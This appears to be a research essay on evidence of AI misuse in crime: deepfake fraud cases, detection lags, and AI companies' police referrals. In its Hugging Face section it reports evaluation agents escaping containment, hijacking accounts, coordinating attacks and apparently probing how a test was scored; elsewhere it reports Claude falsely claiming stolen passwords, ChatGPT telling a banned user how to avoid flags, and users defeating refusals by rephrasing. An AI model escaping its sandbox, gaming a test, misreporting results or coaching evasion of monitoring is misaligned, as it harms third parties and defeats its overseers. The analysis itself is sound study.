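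Sextortion is blackmail with sexual images, and AI lets criminals attempt it without real ones. In March 2023, a 25-year-old Hong Kong man told police that someone had threatened him with a sex video that showed his face on a stranger's body. He knew it was fake and did not fall for it, according to a 2023 editorial in the South China Morning Post. Investigators thought the blackmailer had probably captured his face and voice during a video call.

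The victim of this kind of forgery can reliably identify it as fake because he knows what he has never done, but he is a poor judge of whether the video would convince his family or employer, which is what the threat depends on. The case does not test this, because the blackmail failed. Victims who are more afraid of exposure may pay and never go to the police, so reported cases may over-represent bad fakes and confident victims.

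### The New Hampshire verdicts

Kramer admitted creating the robocalls, but a jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025 (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He had been charged with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). The acquittal gives no reason to doubt that AI was used, since he had admitted to the calls.

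The FCC had already fined him $6 million for displaying a false caller number, under a law that applies whatever the message contains. In a civil case, a federal court entered a default judgment against him because he never appeared, the League of Women Voters reported. The court awarded damages to three voters and permanently barred him from deceptive AI-generated political robocalls. A record of only the criminal verdict in an incident database would be badly misleading.

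There is little evidence on whether the voice deceived anyone. The calls displayed the number of a prominent New Hampshire Democrat, who began to hear from confused strangers. One woman said she had received a call from President Biden, so the imitation seems to have convinced at least her. According to Fortune (2024), Kramer denied that he had suppressed turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, though Biden could still have lost some votes because of the calls. The FCC did not need to resolve this because the law required only an intent to deceive.

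The money and time Kramer spent are better documented than the results he got. He paid $150 and waited a morning for a passable imitation of the president. A human impressionist might have produced one too, but investigators had no reason to find out what one would have charged.

| Case | What the AI did | What people did | Loss | Evidence of AI use | Ability already public? | Uplift shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
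| Arup, 2024 | Faked faces and voices, probably in a recorded video | Phishing email, messages, payment instructions | HK$200 million | Police inference; Arup's confirmation | Yes | Plausible, not measured |
| Impersonated US officials, 2023–25 | Generated voice messages | Texts, long conversations, requests | No total published | FBI statement, basis not given | Yes | No |
| Streamer fraud, sentence in 2026 | Cloned one voice for a confirmation | Fake accounts, signed agreements | About $260,000 | Court records and a guilty plea | Yes, if the fraud came after early 2024 | Plausible, not measured |
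| Hong Kong romance syndicates, 2024–25 | Deepfakes of attractive people | Training, chats, investment pitch | Over HK$360 million and HK$34 million | Police statements after raids | Yes | No |
| Myanmar scam centre, 2026 report | Powered the chat software | Supervision and forced labour | Unknown for this worker | Worker's smuggled records | Yes | Suggestive on scale |
| Hong Kong sextortion, 2023 | Put a face on another body | Video call, threat | None | Victim's knowledge; police opinion | Yes | No |
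| New Hampshire robocall, 2024 | Spoke a script in Biden's voice | Wrote the script, chose the voters, placed 9,581 calls | No money; effect on voting unknown | Emails, payment, admissions, audio analysis | Yes, on a commercial website | Low cost shown, no comparison |

### What a successful fraud proves

None of the seven cases revealed an AI capability that was unknown at the time. They are useful for showing how criminals used known capabilities, but only if AI was really involved.

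Doubtful cases can come to be reported as fact. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* mentions a British energy firm that lost more than £200,000 in 2019 to "AI-generated calls", but doesn't explain how anyone established that the voice was synthetic.

The Hong Kong legislator who prompted the government's answer cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the first quarter of 2024. The police had received one deepfake fraud case from that quarter, the Arup case. The study may have counted something else, such as attempts to fool automated identity checks. But the police count is also incomplete. It starts with the loan fraud of August 2023 and leaves out the blackmail from that March, presumably because blackmail isn't fraud.

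Even when a gang is confirmed to have used AI, its script may explain most of its success. Hong Kong police broke up a romance and inheritance scam that took HK$44 million from 314 people, an average of HK$140,000 each. It relied on fake personas and layers of deception, and 62 of the victims paid a second time. Caixin's (2026) summary of the case doesn't mention AI. If a scam can take this much without AI, finding a chatbot in a similar gang's office is weak evidence that the gang's income depended on it.

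The "guess who I am" scam, in which a caller poses as a relative or friend in trouble, is harder to interpret. Hong Kong recorded 1,385 cases in the first five months of 2026, up 93% on a year earlier, with losses of HK$95 million. 香港中通社's *香港警方打擊電話騙案拘61人涉騙款3000萬港元* (2026) reports the increase without mentioning AI. Callers may have started cloning voices without anyone noticing, or more gangs may be running the scam without AI.

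Some offenders use AI alongside older tools, which makes AI's contribution almost impossible to isolate. In September 2026 Hong Kong police described a gang that opened accounts with forged identity cards and laundered about HK$1.13 million. Its leader had altered the photographs with AI tools and ordinary editing software, according to 香港中通社's *警方全港性執法打擊詐騙等罪行 拘269人涉款3.2億* (2026).

Failed attempts are also informative, though fewer of them become public. By the end of May 2024, Hong Kong police knew of 21 deepfake videos of officials and celebrities online, and had no report of anyone losing money as a direct result. According to ITPro, a Ferrari executive defeated a voice-clone call in 2024 by asking about a book that the person being impersonated had recommended. The cloned voice may have been excellent, but the caller didn't know the answer and voice software couldn't supply it.

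OpenAI's observations are similar. In 2025, the company reported that offenders were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working, and that a Cambodian scam network was trying to become more efficient and make fewer mistakes. It also found that a political manipulation campaign's impact depended more on the reach and coordination of its accounts, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*.

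Even if AI makes a lie no more persuasive, it can still do great harm by letting one worker tell it to 50,000 people. But a case file usually documents one victim's loss in detail and contains little about the thousands of other attempts that would show this increase in scale.

Criminal cases are better evidence of how people behave than of what models can do. If the Hong Kong police are right, Arup's loss shows that an employee may mistake a one-way video for a live meeting. A test of the software's realism would not have revealed this.

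### The offenders who get caught

Kramer was fairly easy to find. He used email, his father's payment account and a calling company that knew him as a client, and he relied on a magician who went to the press. He told the magician that nobody could trace the call because he had faked the number, but the telephone industry traced the call from one company to the next. A subpoena response dated 7 February linked him to the calls, 19 days before he publicly admitted responsibility.

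A more careful offender might have used an open-weight model and told no one. Suppose half of all voice-cloning fraudsters use a commercial service under their own names, and the other half run a model privately and hide the evidence. Nobody knows the real catch rates, but if, for illustration, police caught 10% of the first group and 1% of the second, about 91% of the offenders they caught would have used a commercial service. A researcher who studied only those cases would conclude that 91% of such fraudsters depend on commercial services, when the true figure is 50%.

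The Hong Kong government's three cases fit this pattern. By June 2024 the police had solved the loan fraud, which involved HK$200,000 and a local gang, but not the Arup case, which involved HK$200 million. Three cases can't establish a rule, but the Arup thieves were probably better at hiding than the loan fraudsters.

Case files probably understate what AI can do in expert hands, because beginners are probably easier to catch and skilled offenders should get more out of the same software. The files could also exaggerate how much AI helps the average criminal, since beginners may gain the most from a tool that supplies skills experts already have.

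Evidence that doesn't depend on an arrest can correct some of this. Koorimannil's records came from inside a working scam centre, and the FBI issued its warnings about officials without announcing any arrests. Providers can ban users whom no police force has identified. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025) proposes a taskforce within Britain's National Crime Agency to collect data from across British law enforcement on how criminal groups use AI. Data on groups that the police are still watching would be the most useful for this purpose.

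## Do police learn of dangerous capabilities before developers and evaluators do?

Fraud is a weak test of whether police provide early warning, because the public already knew that AI could imitate voices and write scripts. Hacking and violent attacks are a better test, since developers and governments worry about them enough to evaluate models for them. Dates from both fields suggest that police are rarely the first to learn that a capability exists, though they are sometimes the first to document someone using it to do harm.

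### Four capabilities by date

The table lists early public records of four capabilities. The figures in brackets show how long before or after the first known harmful use each record appeared. Earlier records may exist, and police and companies may have known about a capability long before they published anything about it.

| Capability | First known harmful use | Test or demonstration | Security firm | AI provider | Police or court |
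|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning for fraud | March 2019 (suspected) | April 2017 (23 months before) | July 2019 (4 months after) | January 2023 (46 months after) | October 2021 (31 months after) |
| Malware written by novices | December 2022 | July 2021 (17 months before) | January 2023 (1 month after) | April 2025 (28 months after) | May 2024 (17 months after) |
| Largely automated intrusion | September 2025 | February 2024 (19 months before) | February 2026 (5 months after) | November 2025 (2 months after) | July 2026 (10 months after) |
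| Help with planning an attack | January 2025 | March 2023 (22 months before) | – | January 2025 (6 days after) | January 2025 (6 days after) |

The start-up Lyrebird demonstrated voice cloning from about a minute of speech in 2017, before the first suspected fraud, the 2019 theft from the British energy firm. In July 2019, the security firm Symantec said it knew of three thefts that used executives' cloned voices. A court filing that came to light in October 2021 described a $35 million theft from early 2020. ElevenLabs, whose software was later used to make the fake Biden call, acknowledged misuse of its cloning service in January 2023.

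The first test for malware capabilities was OpenAI's study of Codex, its early code-writing model. The security firm Check Point then found beginners on criminal forums showing off code they had written with ChatGPT, and Tokyo police made an arrest in 2024. In April 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a novice who had built malware beyond their skill.

Researchers at the University of Illinois showed in February 2024 that an agent running on GPT-4 could exploit 11 of 15 weaknesses in test websites. Anthropic reported a real hacking campaign in 2025, and in February 2026 the security firm Gambit described how an intruder had used Claude against Mexican government agencies. OpenAI's testers had also reported that an early version of GPT-4 would produce content useful for planning violent attacks.

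Tests came first in every row, by about a year and a half to two years. This gap overstates the evaluators' lead, because an early test often finds a weak version of the capability. The Codex study concluded that the model did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware. That was probably correct in 2021, but by the end of 2022 beginners were posting their results on forums. Someone who read only the study would have known about the risk without knowing when to start worrying.

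Police or courts were ahead of AI providers in two rows of the table and level with them in a third, partly because providers only began publishing regular reports on misuse in 2024. Security firms were ahead of both on voices and malware, because they read criminal forums, hear from corporate victims and don't have to prove anything in court.

### Cases in which police were early

In May 2024, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man with no background in computing. They suspected him of using answers from several chatbots to assemble malware in March 2023. No victim had complained, and police found no sign that he had used the malware. They were already investigating him for obtaining a SIM card with a false identity.

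Japanese law punishes the creation of malware, so the police could bring a case before anyone was harmed. That is unusual in this field, and the arrest is one of the few in which police recorded a capability early enough to be a useful warning. But making the program was itself the offence, so nobody had to establish whether it would have worked against a company with ordinary defences. The court gave him a suspended sentence that October.

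Later Japanese arrests are weaker evidence about novices. In February 2025 police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 over break-ins to accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile. The boys had used ChatGPT to improve their program, but they also had a huge collection of stolen passwords. A 17-year-old arrested that December over an attack on a chain of internet cafés had reportedly taught himself to program as a child and done well in a security contest.

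Police were quickest in Las Vegas, where a US Army special forces soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that then exploded outside the Trump hotel on 1 January 2025. Six days later, police disclosed that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first case he knew of on American soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's responses had contained only publicly available information, along with warnings against doing harm.

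Police learn of an explosion even if no victim reports it, and detectives routinely search a dead suspect's devices. Because this suspect was dead, there would also be no trial to protect by keeping the evidence secret. The finding is solid, but the case is a poor measure of uplift because the suspect was a special forces soldier who might have managed just as well with a search engine. In June 2025 the FBI disclosed similar chats by the man who had bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May.

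On Christmas Day 2021, a man with a crossbow broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. The exchange became public in 2023, when a British court documented it during his sentencing. Few evaluators were testing for this kind of response, and a test of dangerous knowledge would have missed it because the chatbot had taught him nothing about crossbows.

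AI providers can learn of violent users before the police do. OpenAI, for example, banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months before the 2026 shooting in Canada.

### What Anthropic saw in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Claude helped to find a way in, choose what to steal and write the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. Anthropic could see one user giving Claude instructions, but a police force would probably have encountered 17 separate extortion cases, in which the victims saw stolen files and a threatening note.

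The second report appeared on 13 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Discovery of Autonomous AI Espionage Raises Legal and Regulatory Questions* (2025) describes it as disclosing what Anthropic believed was the first largely autonomous cyber-espionage campaign, run by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group attacked roughly 30 targets and managed to enter a few. Claude's output also included claims to have obtained passwords that did not work. Evaluators would want to know about these false claims, which victims could not have reported.

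The authorities learned of the capability from Anthropic, which told them during its investigation. Outsiders had to take much of the company's account on trust, and some security researchers complained that it had published no technical traces for them to check.

Police officials were describing the same trend. In June 2024 an FBI cyber official said that with AI "a beginner hacker can go to the intermediate level" (The Washington Times, 2024). Nextgov's *AI has leveled the field between cybercriminals and nation-state hackers* (2025) reports that by 30 October 2025 the head of the bureau's Cyber Division was saying that AI had levelled the field between criminals and state hackers. That was two weeks before Anthropic's second disclosure but two months after its first. Both officials were probably right about the direction, but their conference remarks were too general for an evaluator to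 build a test from.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best test so far of whether police learn of dangerous capabilities early came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it believed it had isolated them from the internet. According to OpenAI, the agents got out on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

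Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to monitoring software that uses a language model to separate real alarms from routine activity. By the time it published, the company had logged more than 17,000 actions, concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole campaign, and told law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, and suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had not released and never meant to.

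OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own tests until 20 July, and it told the public the next day. Police had therefore known about the crime for at least four days before OpenAI knew its models had carried it out. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

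A report to police within days of an intrusion is unusually fast for this field, but the public learned nothing about the capability from the police. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened a formal investigation. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, gave the public more information than the police did. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated 20 July, a day before OpenAI named its models.

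The two companies identified the culprit by comparing files. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among material the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Detectives with that name and a subpoena could perhaps have traced it to OpenAI themselves, but it is unclear when Hugging Face found the name or whether the FBI ever received it.

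OpenAI had the earliest evidence but misread it. In May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal software server, and two days later the hacking tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

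Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked user accounts and probed the site in May, nearly two months before the main attack. OpenAI says it has no evidence that its agents' use of exposed Hugging Face accounts that month was connected to the July break-in. If we count from the May activity, the police were about seven weeks late.

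The fullest account of the agents' behaviour came from outsiders OpenAI let in. Two staff members of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

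The outsiders could also read the agents' reasoning, which no victim can do. Hugging Face had inferred from its own logs that the intruder wanted to steal the answers to the test, but METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. Understanding the motive is more useful for preventing a repeat than having more of the victim's logs.

However, their access depended on OpenAI's consent. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley accused the company of giving them too little information and opened his own inquiry. A criminal investigation could compel OpenAI to hand over records, but investigators would need a reason to think someone had committed a crime.

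Other victims never knew there was anything to report. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the transcripts of its own hacking tests, and it found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

### Why a hacking charge needs a person's intent

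If a person had done what the agents did, prosecutors would have little trouble choosing a charge. But a crime generally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind at the time of the act, as Just Security explains. The law does not treat software as a defendant with a mind, so prosecutors need a person, or a company acting through people, to charge.

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its first offence applies to someone "having knowingly accessed a computer without authorization" (govinfo, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*). Department of Justice policy is not to charge unauthorised access unless the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised. When the agents entered Hugging Face, apparently nobody at OpenAI knew they were there.

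Cohen and colleagues see a possible way round this in a clause that applies when someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that running a model skilled at hacking, with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world, shows reckless disregard of a known risk. But recklessness covers only the damage, so the access itself must still be intentional.

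The Morris worm, which supporters of a prosecution often cite, is less similar to OpenAI's case than it sounds. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the two differ, since both were experiments that escaped. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released his program in 1988 so that it would enter other people's computers, and it spread through thousands of them. The appeal court held only that prosecutors need not prove he meant to cause damage. OpenAI, by contrast, had tried, if badly, to keep its agents contained.

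Lawyers quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) disagree about what this means for prosecutors. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not pursue a charge under the law as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks only the first company to suffer such an escape could plead ignorance, because after a second, third or fourth, companies know what their agents can do.

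Kajunju's argument gets stronger with each incident, and OpenAI's own alarms in May and June could help a prosecutor apply it even to the first one. But knowing that an agent might break out of a test is not the same as intending it to enter a particular computer. To accept the argument, a court would have to treat that knowledge as enough to show intent, and no court had ruled on the question when Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

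Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment. He is right, and the comparison shows how serious the conduct was. But an employee has intentions that American law can attribute to the employer. Lawyers are arguing about whether an AI agent has anything equivalent, and the substitution presupposes that it does.

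An executive order signed in June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access" a computer. The order fits the extortionist in Anthropic's August report, because that person chose to break in. It does not resolve the question of intent when an accident happens during testing.

State authorities have used civil law instead. California announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents and that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about them. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Delaware has also served a subpoena.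 These cases may eventually make internal records public, but they began months after OpenAI and METR published their findings.

### How many harmful uses before police document one?

Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It noticed the attack, recognised that AI had carried it out, and reported it within days. A simple calculation shows what happens when victims and investigators are less alert.

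Suppose that victims report 10% of harmful uses of some capability, that someone recognises AI in 10% of the reported cases, and that police investigate 5% of those deeply enough to establish what the AI did. These percentages are invented for illustration. The chance that any one use ends up as a properly documented case is then:

p = 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0005

That is one in 2,000. If there are n uses and each has the same independent chance, police can expect n × p documented cases, and the chance of at least one is:

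1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Harmful uses | Expected documented cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99% |

A capability that criminals use 10,000 times will almost certainly show up in a police file, even though police miss an average of 9,995 of those uses. If criminals use it only 1,000 times, police will more likely than not have no good case. Voice cloning and chatbot-written scripts are visible despite poor reporting because criminals use them so often.

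With the same numbers, if criminals used a new capability 100 times a month, the first documented case would come after 2,000 uses on average, or 20 months. The investigation and any trial would add to this detection lag.

Better police work helps most with common crimes. If investigators recognised AI in half of reported cases instead of a tenth, the chance of documenting at least one of 1,000 uses would rise from 39% to 92%. If there were only ten uses, the chance would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%.

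Real cases are not independent, since a raid on one scam centre can reveal thousands of uses at once, while a gang in a country whose police never act may hide all of its uses. Officers may also find evidence by chance, without any complaint, as they did in Tokyo. The model only illustrates how quickly small percentages multiply into a very small one.

Suppose that only ten people ever try to use AI to build a weapon that could kill thousands. The percentages would be very different for a successful attack, because everyone would notice it and police would investigate it thoroughly, but only after people had died. A failed attempt in a private laboratory has no victim to report it, and a person who gives up tells nobody, so the first attempt that police document could easily be the first that succeeds.

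Counter-terrorism police stop some plots early, through informants, surveillance and tips from relatives. A suspect's seized phone might then show what an AI model had contributed. But the plotter must first attract suspicion in some other way, and someone who consults only an AI model has fewer accomplices who might reveal the plan.

Providers can detect attempted misuse before anyone is harmed. In September 2026 Anthropic reported finding people who had used its models in attempts to develop conventional and biological weapons, according to a statement by the California Attorney General. A plotter who ran an open-weight model privately would escape that monitoring too, and the only advance warning would come from evaluating the model's capabilities.

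## What do AI companies tell the police, and what do the police tell them?

An AI company may be the first to see signs of a planned crime, because some people describe their plans to chatbots. The police learn of these signs only if the company reports them, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. When companies contact the police, they are usually reporting a dangerous person, and evidence that someone is dangerous may reveal very little about the model they used.

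### From an automated flag to a police force

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a ChatGPT conversation can lead to a referral to the police. Automated systems scan what users write and upload. Trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for a deeper investigation, using structured criteria to rate the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time.

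The automated systems find only what the company has decided to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a time when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny human review team that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

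OpenAI's policy does not explain how the company chooses which agency to tell or what information it hands over. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in a Brazilian case, the company passed information about a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release in August 2026 with an electronic bracelet.

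The farmer's lawyer says the farmer is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the police had evidence of what he was thinking but could not tell whether ChatGPT had refused, tried to calm him down or helped. The missing replies could also matter to his defence, since a violent sentence may read differently if it was an answer to a question from ChatGPT.

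OpenAI's published commitment has become firmer. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police, and in its April 2026 policy it wrote that it does notify them. By 2025, Anthropic and Google had published policies that allowed disclosure but did not promise it. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose personal data when it judged this necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Google's policy on government requests allowed disclosure when the company reasonably believed it could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Anthropic's policy did not require the danger to be imminent, so it allowed the company to report more cases than OpenAI's did.

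### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed their mother and 11-year-old brother at home. The attacker then shot dead five students and an educator at the local secondary school before dying by suicide.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months before the shooting. Its automated system flagged the account in June 2025 for discussions of gun violence, and about a dozen employees reviewed it. Some recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled them because the conversations did not meet a "higher threshold", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

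A serious argument for a high threshold is that even an accurate system could report far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A system that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly reports only one in 100,000 of everyone else would send the police 90 correct referrals and about 5,000 mistaken ones. Each mistake could send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a novel.

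But this is mainly an argument against referring people based on an automated flag alone. By the time a dozen employees have read an account and some of them want to call the police, the company has ruled out most of the harmless cases. The police may also know things that the company cannot. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said after the shooting that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which were later returned to their owner. Conversations that looked inconclusive to OpenAI might have looked much worse to an officer who knew that history. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, but it would have given the police both sets of information.

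OpenAI may have had a second chance to make that referral. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in outside experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, which suggests that the change began before the shooting. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria if it discovered the account now. Reviewing earlier bans under those criteria might therefore have alerted police to the attacker in time. The letter does not mention such a review.

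The attacker also had a second account. OpenAI tries to detect banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. The account's contents became public in September, when Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones reported on them after reading large parts of the chat history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises what Follman found. When told about the ban, ChatGPT explained what had triggered it and suggested how to word requests to avoid another flag. The model sometimes refused to discuss attacks, but the attacker got round refusals by repeating requests or changing them slightly.

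Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer. Either the systems flagged the account and human review failed again, or they didn't flag it and the user may have learned from the model how to evade OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI promised the Canadian government a direct point of contact for the police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds its automated systems use. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town in April. In October the company announced that ChatGPT would give teenagers less practical information about weapons and could end chats in which a user kept returning to the idea of hurting someone.

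Victims and their families sued OpenAI in the United States. In September, witnesses to the shooting announced another 30 lawsuits. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then filed its own suit over OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

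The new lawsuits also allege that in June 2025 OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked the advice to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. It has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' and families' cases, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). If the cases go ahead, the plaintiffs may obtain internal records that show whether the reviewers disagreed about the danger or about the company's reputation.

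### More than 200 referrals in three months

In a post on 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter, or a little more than two a day. As Rijo points out, OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in any earlier quarter.

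Without an earlier figure, it is impossible to tell whether the number is high because more users are making threats or because OpenAI lowered its threshold after Tumbler Ridge. It is also impossible to tell how often the company is right without knowing the outcomes of its referrals. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to news reports of the Brazilian farmer's case, in which the accused denies guilt, and a cyberstalking case in Florida. OpenAI chose both cases itself, so they are weak evidence about the other 200 referrals.

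OpenAI also did not report how often ChatGPT had refused to help the people the company referred, or how often it had given them something useful. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, beginning in early 2027, with anonymised examples of "how violence-related harm manifests". Those examples would be valuable to evaluators if they included the model's replies, but OpenAI has not committed to including them or to publishing outcomes.

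### Laws that require a report

Canada's main legislative response is Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that it would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and would set up protocols for stepping in when a case involves violence or a risk of users harming themselves. Such a protocol might involve calling the police or only showing the user a helpline number. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs an AI safety group in Canada, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

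The European Union already had a reporting duty that may cover some chatbots. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime need only be "likely to take place", a lower threshold than OpenAI's, which requires an imminent risk. It is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting, since lawmakers wrote the rule with services such as social networks in mind.

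The United States has no general duty of this kind, but it requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. Providers send these reports to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. Experience with this duty is the best available evidence of what compulsory reporting by AI companies would produce.

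NCMEC counted about 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, about 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. But Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material while scanning data it had collected to train its models. The label "AI-related" therefore covered a huge number of images that were not made by AI, much as the FBI's tag covers complaints that only mention AI.

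The police could do almost nothing with Amazon's reports, which NCMEC told Bloomberg were "inactionable" because Amazon did not say where the material had come from. American law requires providers to file reports but largely lets them decide which details to include. The rise from 67,000 reports to more than a million is therefore poor evidence of any change in what offenders or models were doing.

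OpenAI's reports are a better guide, though they are also easy to misread. *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026, compared with about 75,000 a year earlier. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that supplementary reports on serious cases add to the count. It reports both uploads and requests. Uploading an existing abuse image is a crime, but it reveals nothing about what the model can generate. A request shows only what the user wanted, unless the report also records whether the model complied.

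OpenAI filed about 63,000 CyberTipline reports per quarter in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the number of referrals it announced for the third quarter. Much of this difference arises because software can recognise a known abuse image by comparing it with a database, and possessing the image is a crime. With a violent conversation, someone has to judge what the writer intends, and writing it is often legal.

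A legal duty to report also changes a company's incentives. A provider can be fined for knowingly failing to report abuse material, but not for sending a report that nobody can use. A similar duty for threats of violence would probably have brought the June 2025 account to the attention of the Canadian police. It would also have encouraged companies to send them thousands of much weaker cases, so lawmakers would need to specify what a useful report contains as well as when to send one.

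### What the police ask for

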